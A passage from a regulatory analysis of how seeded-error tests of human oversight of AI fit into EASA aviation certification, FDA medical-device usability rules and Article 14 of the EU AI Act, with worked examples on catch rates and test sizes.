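DO-178C also doesn't fit the AI itself well. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, explains that the existing standards assume developers work from requirements, whereas a machine learning model gets its behaviour from data. An engineer can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it implements, but can't do this for a number in a trained model.

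### Where the evidence about crews belongs

CS 25.1302 is the certification specification for equipment that the crew of a large aeroplane uses on the flight deck. EASA explains that paragraphs (a) to (c) are meant to stop the design from contributing to crew errors. Paragraph (c) also requires equipment to let the crew intervene in a manner appropriate to the task, which is the closest the rule comes to oversight. Because errors will happen anyway, paragraph (d) requires equipment to let the crew manage them as far as practicable. It assumes that the crew acts in good faith and excludes errors of skill in flying the aircraft by hand.

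AMC 25.1302 lists the kinds of evidence a developer can use, from a statement that the design resembles an approved one to analyses, evaluations and tests. An evaluation can use a mock-up or a simulator that differs from the final product, while a test needs equipment that conforms to the final design. The more novel and complex the equipment, the more evidence the authority will want. Crews should be representative of the pilots who will use the equipment.

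A seeded-error test can provide both kinds of evidence. The developer of the diversion assistant could run a small test in a simulator during design, while the display is still cheap to change, and the full test on the final equipment.

A missed AI error can reasonably be described as either an equipment failure or a human error. A developer could argue that the AI made the mistake, so it is an equipment failure and belongs in the safety assessment. EASA, however, counts accepting an AI's output without critically evaluating it as a human error, an "error of commission", which belongs in the human factors file. The human factors file should therefore hold the test, and the safety assessment should refer to the result wherever it relies on the crew.

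| Evidence for the diversion assistant | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| How severe a wrong proposal is, and what the crew must do about it | Safety assessment (ARP4754B) |
| How often the AI proposes an unsuitable airport | AI assurance |
| Whether the display and the reject function work | Software verification (DO-178C) |
| How often crews reject unsuitable airports and accept suitable ones | Human factors compliance (CS 25.1302) |
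| What crews must know and do | Flight manual and training |

The risk is that the files can contradict each other even when each one is complete. For example, the safety assessment could be based on crews always noticing the system's errors, when the human factors tests found that they noticed 70% of the time.

### EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance that sets objectives for developers and suggests "anticipated" means of compliance. EASA is already applying its concept papers to real projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements an authority writes for a design that existing rules don't adequately cover. The UK CAA has also drafted a special condition, *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, which includes "enabling trust by end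 users" among the challenges of machine learning.

The concept paper classifies AI systems by how they work with the end user:

| Level | Role of the AI | EASA's example | Human factors guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds information without changing how the user works | A display that detects nearby traffic | Existing rules such as CS 25.1302 |
| 1B | Supports the user's decisions | An assistant that proposes a diversion | New objectives on explanations |
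| 2A | Does allocated tasks to help the user reach a goal | An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Existing rules adapted for teamwork with AI |
| 2B | Works jointly with the user and can argue its case | A virtual co-pilot | Further objectives on communication and teamwork |
| 3A | Works independently, and the user can override it when needed | One person managing several drones | Still to come |
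| 3B | Works without an end user | A fully autonomous flight | None for end users |

The diversion assistant is Level 1B. The X-ray tool probably is too, because the inspector makes every decision. If the tool released parts unless an inspector objected, it would be Level 2, where the AI can act automatically under human oversight.

A system needs an oversight test if its safety assessment relies on the user, and its level isn't a good guide to this. A traffic display, for example, is Level 1A and needs no new human factors guidance, but pilots who get used to it may look out of the window less and miss an aircraft that the display fails to show.

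*Explanations.* Under EASA's objective EXP-12, the developer should define explanations that let users "assess the appropriateness of the decision / action as expected". This nearly describes the judging step in oversight. EASA suggests that an explanation could include the AI's goal, the circumstances it considered and the sources of its data. The diversion assistant, for example, would show the runway length and where it came from. But a developer can satisfy the wording with a sensible specification, and only a test with seeded errors can show whether the explanation helps crews reject wrong proposals.

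Two related objectives affect how to set up such a test. Objective EXP-14 lets users customise the level of detail where the system offers that option, and EASA notes that users who trust a system might accept less detail. The users who trust it most could therefore have the least information for catching an error, so the test should include the least detailed setting. EASA also says that explanations may come after the decision when time is short. Those explanations come too late to help the crew catch the error, so the developer shouldn't count on them.

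*Handling warnings from the system.* Objective EXP-18 calls for training and procedures for handling the results of two automatic monitors. It is easy to misread as requiring users to monitor outputs themselves. One monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, the conditions for which the developer guarantees the AI's performance. The other checks the AI's level of confidence. For example, if the X-ray tool receives an image of a material it was not trained on, it might display "outside domain", and under the procedure the inspector would read the image without the AI. Under Objective EXP-19, users should also get information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act on it.

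These procedures are useful, and a tester can check them by triggering each warning. But a confident error on an ordinary image triggers neither monitor, so users get no warning. An oversight test therefore needs many errors of this kind.

If procedures require someone to validate the AI's decision, the developer should, under Objective HF-04, give the system the ability to request a cross-check from the user. EASA compares this with the "two man rule", under which a second person checks certain actions before they happen. The suggested means of compliance are more demanding than the objective, because the user should also get the information in time, have enough time to intervene given how much there is to read, and still understand the situation afterwards.

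A "Confirm?" pop-up would satisfy the objective itself, even if crews always pressed "yes". Testers can set a stricter requirement in the means of compliance. For example, if crews have 30 seconds to check a proposal before it takes effect, the test should record how many wrong proposals they reject in that time.

Under objectives HF-05 and HF-08, a Level 2B system should be able to propose a better solution than the user's and argue for it. This could help a crew that has fixed on a bad plan, but the AI may also argue for a short runway that the crew has correctly rejected. A test of such a system should let the AI argue back as it would in service, and testers should score the crew's final decision.

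EASA expects AI to bring new human errors. It warns that users may rely on a system without understanding its limits, and that they are more likely to accept wrong outputs at Level 2A than at 1B, and more likely still at 2B. But its error-management objectives mostly concern the user's own mistakes. Under HF-28 to HF-30, the system should tolerate these mistakes, give the user a chance to detect them and inform the user efficiently. For example, if a pilot types letters in a field that requires a number, the system should prompt for the entry again. This protects against mistakes in typing a runway length, but not against the pilot accepting an incorrect length from the AI.

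EASA's paper does call for evidence from users in a few places. Under HF-26, which concerns errors caused by poor design, it recommends "rigorous user testing" with a broad range of expected users. Under HF-27, on teamwork between people and AI, the developer should use trials to show that the system's representation of the situation matches the user's understanding. When an AI replaces one of two people, a review of the procedures should ensure that cross-checking remains at least as effective as before. This last provision is the most useful to a tester because it provides a benchmark. If two pilots catch 95% of unsuitable airports, one pilot and an AI should catch at least 95%.

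In its objectives on explanations, teamwork and error management, EASA sets no minimum catch rate, number of participants or pass criterion, and it doesn't ask for requirements-based tests of oversight. The nearest wording is in the part on safety risk mitigation, an extra layer of protection for when a developer can't fully meet the objectives on explainability or on training the model. EASA wants developers to evaluate that layer in the safety assessment and, if necessary, to define and verify safety requirements for it. Its examples are mainly technical, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup system. But if a developer presents the user as part of the protection, an assessor could reasonably ask for a verified requirement for the user's role too.

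### NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03

The EU AI Act applies to aviation mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight. Aviation authorities therefore keep their own certification process, and EASA has to work the requirements into it.

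On 10 November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in the areas that Article 108 covers, and should allow other areas of aviation to follow later. It deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the framework will at first limit how critical an AI system can be, and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

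The proposal also moves over-reliance from the ethics objectives to human factors, as shown in Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. This is sensible because human factors specialists are more likely than an ethics panel to put users in a simulator and count the errors they miss.

EASA's summaries of the proposal mention neither a catch rate nor requirements-based tests with users. EASA (2026) comes closer in a discussion paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It calls for a "clear and workable human role" and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests that authorities ask developers whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A developer could answer this question much better with an oversight test than with an opinion from experienced pilots.

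Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) describes it as the final concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. It adds other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and explores Level 3 systems, whose users may be remote or absent. If there is no user, the safety assessment can't rely on one to catch errors. Tests with a remote user would have to include the delays and limited view caused by distance.

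Neither document is final. Comments on the NPA closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported on 10 September that EASA's responses were still pending. A second NPA, meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, had not appeared either. Comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026, and in September EASA still referred to it as a proposal. The changes could be broad, since EASA intends the rulemaking task to amend all related certification specifications and their guidance. Because the rules leave so much open for now, a developer should agree on the requirement and the test plan with the authority in writing before recruiting crews.

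### The gap in ED-324/ARP6983

The new industry standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will not soon settle how the test fits into certification. It covers how to develop and verify the part of a system that contains a trained model, and leaves the existing standards for systems and ordinary software in place. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025), a presentation of the draft by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, puts human factors outside the scope of the first issue.

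Leaving them out is understandable, because the draft had already drawn about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and a standard for trained models doesn't have to cover everything. But a developer who follows it will have good evidence of how often the AI is wrong and no evidence of how often users notice its errors.

The standard doesn't cover people, and this omission matters more because developers can use the standard only when the hazard assessment calls for Level C or lower, which can depend on an untested claim about people. If the developer of the diversion assistant assumes that crews always reject a short runway, the AI is Level D and the standard applies. If crews may accept one, the AI is Level B or A and the standard doesn't apply. An assessor should look at the claim about crews before reading any of the evidence about the model.

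A subgroup of the committee is working on human factors and plans guidance on developing AI that meets end users' needs. SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish the first issue of the standard in June 2026. That month, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the planned date as the end of 2026.

### The dispute over putting numbers on human error

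A minimum catch rate is based on the assumption that testers can estimate how often people make a certain mistake. Aviation authorities have long been sceptical of this. In its summary of AMC 25.1302, EASA describes crew error as "impossible to predict", at least in terms of probability, and AMC 25.1309 also treats calculating this probability as infeasible.

The sceptics have good reasons. Crews can make mistakes in more ways than anyone can list, and how often they make them depends on fatigue, weather, training and what has just happened. Testers can't seed an error that nobody has thought of, and EASA expects AI systems to fail in ways that are still unknown. The rates that matter in aviation are also far too low to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that crews make a mistake no more than once in 100,000 opportunities would take about 300,000 trials without a mistake. A number can also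 do harm by looking more certain than it is, especially if a developer uses it to excuse a worse AI.

A catch rate is a much narrower measure than the probability of crew error. It applies to stated errors, users and working conditions, and testers measure it instead of predicting it from the design. The aviation industry already measures how reliably inspectors find cracks, and engineers use the results to decide how often to inspect an aircraft. Nuclear safety analysts have included probabilities of operator error in their risk models for decades.

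A developer who assumes that the crew will catch the AI's errors, instead of estimating how often they will, is in effect using a catch rate of 100% in the safety assessment. In the experiments with clinicians and programmers, users often caught between a third and two thirds of the AI's errors. Pilots may do much better, but they are very unlikely to catch every error.

The two sides are mostly right about different things. A test can show that crews reject at least 90% of a certain kind of wrong proposal in a simulator, but not how many errors of every kind they will make per flight hour. A practical compromise is to require a minimum catch rate before relying on the crew at all, without multiplying that rate into the probability of an accident. If crews reach the minimum, the developer can present the result alongside the usual evidence that the display is clear, the workload is acceptable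 and the crew has enough time.

It also helps to do the safety calculation with a catch rate of zero. Suppose crews use the diversion assistant once in 1,000 flight hours, and one proposal in 10,000 names a runway that is too short. That happens once in 10 million flight hours. If the effect is hazardous, this rate meets the limit without any help from the crew. The crew's oversight is then an extra margin, and the developer and the authority don't need to agree about human error.

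If the effect is catastrophic, the limit is one in a billion, so crews could miss at most one wrong proposal in 100. Verifying this would take 299 independent trials without a miss, and the authority might still refuse to multiply the result into the calculation. In this case, a better option is to have the software that displays the runway length and the landing distance also compare them and block any proposal that fails. Developers can test that check under DO-178C, and the crew becomes the second line of defence instead of the only one.

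Some judgements can't be reduced to comparing two numbers, and the crew may be the only protection against a bad one. In that case, the developer should expect a long discussion with the authority and should have it before the test. If they can't agree on how much the test result will count, it would be wiser to give the AI a less critical task.

### Tracing the X-ray example

The X-ray tool stays on the ground, so the rules for equipment installed on an aircraft, including CS 25.1302, don't apply to it directly. The shop works under a maintenance organisation approval, and its inspectors need a recognised qualification. But the tool still affects whether a cracked part flies. The EASA discussion paper proposes that an organisation should qualify such a tool, meaning formally show that it is fit for its purpose, if a safety-related activity relies on its outputs without people fully and independently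 verifying them. The level of qualification should match the risk. With full and independent verification, the organisation may not have to qualify the tool. DO-178C has a similar rule for the tools that software developers use.

Having an inspector look at every image would give the shop only a weak argument for not qualifying the tool. The inspectors see the AI's answer while they read the image, so their check isn't independent. It isn't full either, since inspectors missed ten of the 100 wrongly cleared cracks in the hypothetical test from the section on scoring. A second inspection with a different method, such as ultrasound, would come much closer to what EASA describes.

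The shop can still organise its evidence the way an aircraft developer would. The following table traces the hazard of a cracked part through to the test report, using the results of that test:

| Item | Content | Follows from | File |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: hazard | A cracked part returns to service after the AI wrongly clears it | | Safety assessment |
| S1: safety objective | The shop releases at most 0.02% of cracked parts this way | H1 | Safety assessment |
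| A1: AI requirement | The AI wrongly clears at most 1% of cracked parts | S1 | AI assurance |
| O1: oversight requirement | Inspectors hold the part and mark the crack within four minutes in at least 98% of these cases | S1, A1 | Human factors |
| D1: display requirement | The screen shows the whole image, with nothing covering the part | O1 | Software verification |
| D2: hold requirement | The software blocks the release of any part that an inspector holds | O1 | Software verification |
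| P1: working procedure | Inspectors take the one-day course and read up to 15 images an hour | O1 | Maintenance procedures |
| T1: test cases | 20 inspectors, ten from each shift, each read five images of wrongly cleared cracks among 185 others | O1, P1 | Test plan |
| R1: result | Inspectors catch 90 of 100, which supports a catch rate of at least 82%: fail | T1 | Test report |
| C1: consequence | Every part that the AI clears gets another independent check for cracks | R1, S1 | Safety assessment |

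In this example, the display, the hold function and the training course could all pass their own checks. An assessor would learn about the missed cracks only by tracing O1 to the test report.

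## How the test fits into medical device approval and the EU AI Act

Manufacturers of medical devices routinely test their products with users before approval, so developers of medical AI systems can include an oversight test in that testing. The usual test is designed to find faults in the interface, though, and a device can pass it without any participant having seen a wrong AI output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems but doesn't mention tests with users.

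### Usability testing of medical devices

IEC 62366-1 is the international standard for making medical devices safe to use. A manufacturer that follows it describes the intended users and working conditions, identifies how people could cause harm through the interface, improves the design in early trials, and tests the finished product in the scenarios that could lead to harm. Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists IEC 62366-1 among the standards that the FDA recognises. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) sets out a similar process in more detail.

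The process starts with a use-related risk analysis, which lists each task users do with the device, how it could go wrong and what harm could follow. It also identifies the critical tasks. For the AI tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans, opening the right patient's scan is a critical task, while changing the colour of the highlighting probably isn't.

The FDA judges use errors mainly by severity, because their probability is very hard to determine and many appear only when people try the device. So, unlike the X-ray shop, device manufacturers don't normally derive a minimum catch rate from the analysis.

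In the final validation, representative users perform every critical task with the finished design. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user population, whereas IEC 62366-1 does not specify a number. Populations are distinct if they use the device for different tasks, or if differences in their knowledge or ability are likely to affect how they use it. If both radiologists and emergency doctors read the CT tool's results, the manufacturer should recruit at least 30 people, 15 from each group. Participants should live in the United States and, with rare exceptions, not work for the manufacturer.

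The FDA also rejects the "think aloud" technique in this test, because people don't narrate their thoughts in normal use. This matters for oversight too, because a radiologist who has to explain why she accepts a result may check it more carefully than usual.

The FDA sets no pass rate for the validation test, and 15 users would be too few to verify a high one. It wants the results to show no use errors that could cause serious harm and could be prevented or reduced by a better design. Suppose two of 15 radiologists report a bleed on the wrong side because the tool's left and right labels are small. The manufacturer has to fix the labels and test them again, even if the other 13 radiologists reported the correct side.

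The FDA accepts serious errors that remain in a design only if the manufacturer has analysed their causes and shown that it can't practicably reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. It does not accept a promise to fix a known fault in the next version. It accepts a plan for more training or a new warning in the manual only if the manufacturer has data showing that it works. Under this rule, if radiologists accept wrong AI outputs, the developer could not settle the matter by adding a page about automation bias to the manual without data showing that the page helps.

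The current edition of FDA's guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), came out in August. The revision updated definitions and moved the advice on writing the report to another document. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the core expectations are unchanged. Research Collective, another consultancy, also advises manufacturers that they don't need to rebuild their existing process.

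### How a device can pass without an AI error

Suppose the CT tool misses a bleed and the radiologist signs off. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, a mistake counted as a use error only if it was "not caused solely by device failure". The missed bleed can count as a use error because the radiologist's acceptance of the AI's mistake contributed to it. The FDA also recognises hazards that involve both the device and its use. A manufacturer can therefore include wrong AI outputs in the validation.

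A validation can also leave out the tool's errors by accident. A task list based on the normal workflow might read "open the scan, read the tool's result, confirm the report". If the tool is right in every scenario, all 15 radiologists can do these tasks perfectly, and the validation provides no evidence about oversight.

The remedy is to add a task such as "report a bleed that the tool has not marked". This is a critical task because a radiologist who fails at it could seriously harm a patient. The test must then include a scan with a bleed that the tool missed. This applies even if the tool rarely misses one, because the FDA recommends including rare scenarios based on how severe the harm could be.

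A validation that shows each person one or two wrong outputs can reveal why users miss errors, but the manufacturer still needs a seeded-error test to measure how many errors they miss.

Whether the FDA sees any of this depends on a second document. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall about the rules that took effect on 1 August, explains the three categories of submission:

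| Category | Typical case | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modified device whose use has not changed | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | A device without critical tasks, or with a simple and familiar interface | A rationale for not submitting validation data |
| 3 | A device with critical tasks and, for example, a complex interface | A full report with validation results |

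These rules focus largely on the interface, as one of the FDA's examples shows. If a manufacturer improves the algorithm of a system that detects lesions in the digestive tract without changing what users see, the change falls into Category 1, and the manufacturer doesn't have to submit new validation data from users. This is reasonable for finding interface faults, because the screen is the same. But the new algorithm may make different errors, and users may catch a smaller share of them.

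The categories determine only what a manufacturer submits. FDA staff stressed at the town hall that manufacturers must still decide under their own quality system when to test. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, writes that reviewers generally expect human factors results, so a company should be prepared to share them even if it thinks the guidance doesn't require it.

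The FDA also encourages manufacturers to send in a draft test protocol before the validation. For an AI system, this is the best time to ask whether the scenarios should include wrong outputs and, if so, how many.

### AI-enabled devices and decision support

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, with an appendix on usability evaluation. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, describe the draft's human factors advice as fairly extensive. But the draft is marked as not for implementation, and an FDA agenda lists it among the documents still to be finalised. A developer can use it to prepare for a reviewer's questions, but can't cite it as a settled rule.

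In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision support software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. One condition, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* explains, is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that meets this and the other three conditions doesn't need FDA approval as a device, partly because a person is supposed to be able to check it.

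The CT tool doesn't qualify for the exemption, which excludes software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out. A program that reads a patient's chart and recommends an antibiotic might qualify.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to CITI Program, a provider of research training, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain the intended users, the inputs, how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and its known limitations. The FDA also warns of automation bias, especially in urgent settings, and says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails the review condition because clinicians lack time to check.

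The FDA now considers both time pressure and the level of automation when deciding whether clinicians can review a recommendation independently, National Law Review reports. Until January, it treated time pressure as part of a different condition. Both factors belong here because they affect whether a person can realistically check an output. But according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the 6 January version of the guidance did not specifically mention AI.

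A clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation may not do so, or may review it and miss the mistake. In the randomised trial with altered ChatGPT advice, physicians could see the whole case and still did worse when the advice was wrong.

The developer of the antibiotic program can use a small seeded-error test to find out whether the explanation lets doctors check its recommendations. Doctors see the software's normal explanations and have the usual amount of time, but some of the recommendations are wrong, such as a penicillin for a patient whose chart mentions an allergy. If most of them prescribe the penicillin, the explanation doesn't give them a workable way to check. The exemption depends on the software's intended purpose, so a poor result might not change its legal status, but the developer would have a good reason to change the display or the claim.

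### What reader studies add

A reader study is a controlled comparison of how clinicians interpret cases with and without an AI system. For software used during a procedure, researchers can compare groups of patients instead. Both designs provide evidence about how people and AI perform together, which a test of the algorithm alone can't do. For example, the FDA requires both clinical performance testing and testing of the algorithm by itself for software that detects lesions during endoscopy, according to the rule reproduced by Emerging Technology Observatory.

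CADDIE, an AI system that helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy, went through such a trial. According to Innolitics, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 42.9% of examinations with the AI and 35.9% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 13.7 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the system helps on average, but the two percentages don't give a catch rate, because they don't show how often the AI missed an adenoma that the doctor then found. Adenomas that both missed aren't in the results, because nobody knew they were there.

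When a reader study uses cases with known diagnoses, the manufacturer already has the data to report separately how readers did on the cases the AI got wrong. An assessor should always ask for that result, because an overall gain can hide a low catch rate, as in the X-ray comparison.

If the AI misses only six of the bleeds in a study, those six are too few to represent everything it might miss. A manufacturer that plans to rely on users' oversight should therefore include many more AI errors in the reader study from the start. One study can then support both claims, that the AI helps and that users catch its mistakes.

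### The abilities listed in Article 14

The EU AI Act approaches the subject from the overseer's side. European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, has the same wording as before that month's amendments to the Act. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. A test can check most of them, as in this example of a tool that scores job applicants:

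| Article 14(4) | What testers can do | Sign of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Seed errors, including CVs in formats the tool can't read | Recruiters don't notice that the tool has dropped a degree |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Compare recruiters' decisions with a wrong score and with no score | Recruiters reject more good applicants when the tool scores them too low |
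| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Ask recruiters what an output means and what they would do next | They read a score of 70 as a 70% chance of success, when it is a rank |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Include wrong scores to correct and right ones to leave alone | Recruiters recognise a wrong score but don't change the ranking |
| (e) Stop the system safely | Simulate a fault while the tool is sending rejections | Rejections still go out after a recruiter presses "stop" |

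The comparison for point (b) measures the effect of automation bias, not awareness of it. Point (e) is the closest to an ordinary software test, but the recruiter has to both realise that something is wrong and press the button.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. (This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.)

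The same lookalikes can fool both people, so testers can't calculate the pair's error rate by multiplying the two individual rates, just as they can't for an inspector and an AI. Instead, they should include known false matches in the test and score the pair's joint decision.

### What the provider and the deployer each have to do

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers are "enabled" to do the five things. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build measures for this into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

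For the recruitment tool, the provider might build in a view that shows the original CV next to each score and specify that recruiters review no more than 20 applicants an hour. The deployer then has to organise the work accordingly. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

"Enabled" therefore makes the provider responsible for supplying a system and instructions with which suitable people can do the job, but not for every error that a recruiter misses. An oversight test is a direct way to show that suitable people can do it. If trained recruiters with the recommended workload catch 92% of the seeded errors, the provider has evidence that they are enabled, but if they catch 40%, the provider can't simply blame the deployer's staff.

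The result applies only under the conditions of the test, so the provider should state those conditions in the instructions for use. If a deployer has its recruiters review 60 applicants an hour, the provider's 92% is little evidence about that workplace, and the deployer should reduce the workload or run its own test. Only the deployer can give recruiters the authority to override the tool. A recruiter may recognise every wrong score and still correct none of them because her manager asks for a written justification each time she disagrees with the tool.

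### Who assesses the system, and from when

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The first group was originally due on 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The new dates come from European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and Article 43, as adopted in 2024, determines who assesses whether a system conforms:

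| High-risk system | Example | Who assesses conformity | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, except biometrics | A tool that scores job applicants | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics in Annex III | Remote face recognition | The provider, or an independent notified body if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product covered by Annex I, section A | AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment | Whoever assesses the product under its own rules, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

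Annex III covers stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Separate rules apply to aviation. The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market, so the provider of an older system should check whether and when the requirements apply.

For most Annex III systems, nobody outside the company has to examine the evidence before the system goes on sale. This makes the pass criterion more important, since the company selling the recruitment tool also decides whether it passes. A provider can make its assessment more credible by writing down and dating the criterion before the test and having someone outside the development team score the responses.

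Annex IV of the AI Act requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the human oversight measures, a description of the testing procedures, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The oversight test report belongs with those reports, and the assessment of the oversight measures should refer to it. If the provider relies on users to reduce a risk, the catch rate also belongs in the risk management file.

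For a medical device, most of the documentation for an oversight test overlaps with the usability file. A manufacturer can use one test for both device approval and the EU AI Act, as long as both files describe the same users, errors and conditions.

### The standards meant to fill in the details

Article 14 sets no catch rate, number of participants or test method. Standards are supposed to make its requirements more concrete. Langer and colleagues name two that were still in development in 2025: the trustworthiness framework of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and ISO/IEC 42105, an international document on human oversight.

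The European standard has more legal weight than ISO/IEC 42105. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42105 is meant as guidance, so it would recommend practices rather than require them.

In 2025, it was undecided whether either document would call for tests with users. A provider planning a test should check whether the latest text of each requires representative users to take part, the test to include wrong outputs, and a pass criterion to be set beforehand. A requirement only to "consider" automation bias would not settle any of these points.

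A general standard on verifying AI systems won't necessarily fill this gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft on verification and validation analysis, covers mathematical proofs, simulation and statistical evaluation. Its contents include an annex on evaluating explanations but no clause on whether users catch errors. After a ballot in summer 2025, the draft went back to the committee.

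### Does the law require proof that oversight works?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act can be read as requiring only a suitable design. Article 14(1) requires providers to design systems so that people "can" effectively oversee them. The overseers must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't mention an experiment or a success rate. The provider also doesn't hire, train or supervise the deployer's staff. On this reading, a clear display, good instructions, a working override and a stop button are enough.

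The opposite reading relies on the word "effectively" and on Article 14(2)'s purpose of preventing or minimising risks. A display that looks suitable but lets most errors through doesn't serve that purpose. Article 9, on risk management, strongly supports this reading because it requires testing to ensure that a high-risk system complies with the requirements in the same section of the Act, which include Article 14. It also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. But it doesn't explicitly require users to take part, so a provider could argue that testing the override function is enough.

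*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance advisory firm, takes a position between the two. It argues that the overseer must be able to override the system, and cites the European Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. Under those guidelines, adding a person who can't in fact overturn a system's output doesn't take the system out of the high-risk class. But the paper also argues that regulators can observe only procedure, such as whether a company has assigned and trained someone, and that procedure is a poor indicator of whether that person can override the system.

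It is right about procedure but understates what regulators can observe. A seeded-error test shows whether users can catch and correct errors, at least for the errors, users and conditions in the test. A regulator can read the report, check how the provider chose the errors and, if necessary, ask for the test to be repeated.

The Act probably doesn't require a user test in every case, but some providers will likely struggle to show compliance without one. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. A review of the design may be enough if the recruitment tool only sorts CVs by date and the recruiter reads every one. But if the CT tool's risk assessment depends on radiologists catching bleeds the tool misses, a design review doesn't test whether they do.

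Courts may ask before regulators do whether users can catch and correct an AI system's errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive includes duties to disclose evidence and allows courts to presume a defect in some cases, for example when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A provider sued over an error that a user missed could defend itself better with a test report than with a description of the override button.

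### The cost for small firms

Tests with users are expensive, and Langer and colleagues warn that unclear requirements are hardest on small businesses without a compliance department. Some of these businesses might give up on AI.

The cost depends mostly on how high the catch rate has to be. Suppose a small company wants to verify that radiologists catch at least 90% of the bleeds its CT tool misses. It recruits 20 radiologists, who each read 80 scans, including four with a bleed the tool missed. At three minutes per scan, this takes 80 hours in total. The missed bleeds provide 80 trials, which count as about 61 independent ones if each person's results are moderately similar, as assumed earlier (a ρ of 0.1). That is enough if the radiologists miss no more than two bleeds. To verify 98%, the company would need at least 49 radiologists and 196 hours, and the radiologists could not miss any.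 Preparing the scans and analysing the results would add to the cost in both cases.

A company that makes a medical device can probably spare 80 hours for the test, especially if it needs a reader study anyway, but a five-person company with a recruitment tool may not be able to. A company that small can limit the test to errors that could do serious harm and use design reviews and usability sessions for the rest. It can also make the system depend less on users to catch errors, for instance by having the tool sort applications without rejecting anyone.

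Small deployers can use the provider's report instead of running their own test. A clinic with three doctors doesn't have to repeat an experiment with 20 radiologists if its doctors have similar training and the same display and workload. The clinic has to check that these conditions match, but checking is much cheaper than running a test.

Small providers could also share a set of test cases, perhaps through a trade association. The association would have to keep the cases secret from users and replace them regularly. Each provider would still have to run the cases through its own AI, because each AI will make different errors.

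Lawmakers can also lower the cost. The original Omnibus proposal included proportionality measures for certain companies, according to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. But Article 14 has no exemption for small firms, and it would be hard to justify one where users are the main protection against serious harm. A missed bleed is just as dangerous when a small company made the tool. A company that can't afford to test whether radiologists catch such errors shouldn't claim that its tool is safe because they will.

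## Keeping the result valid after approval

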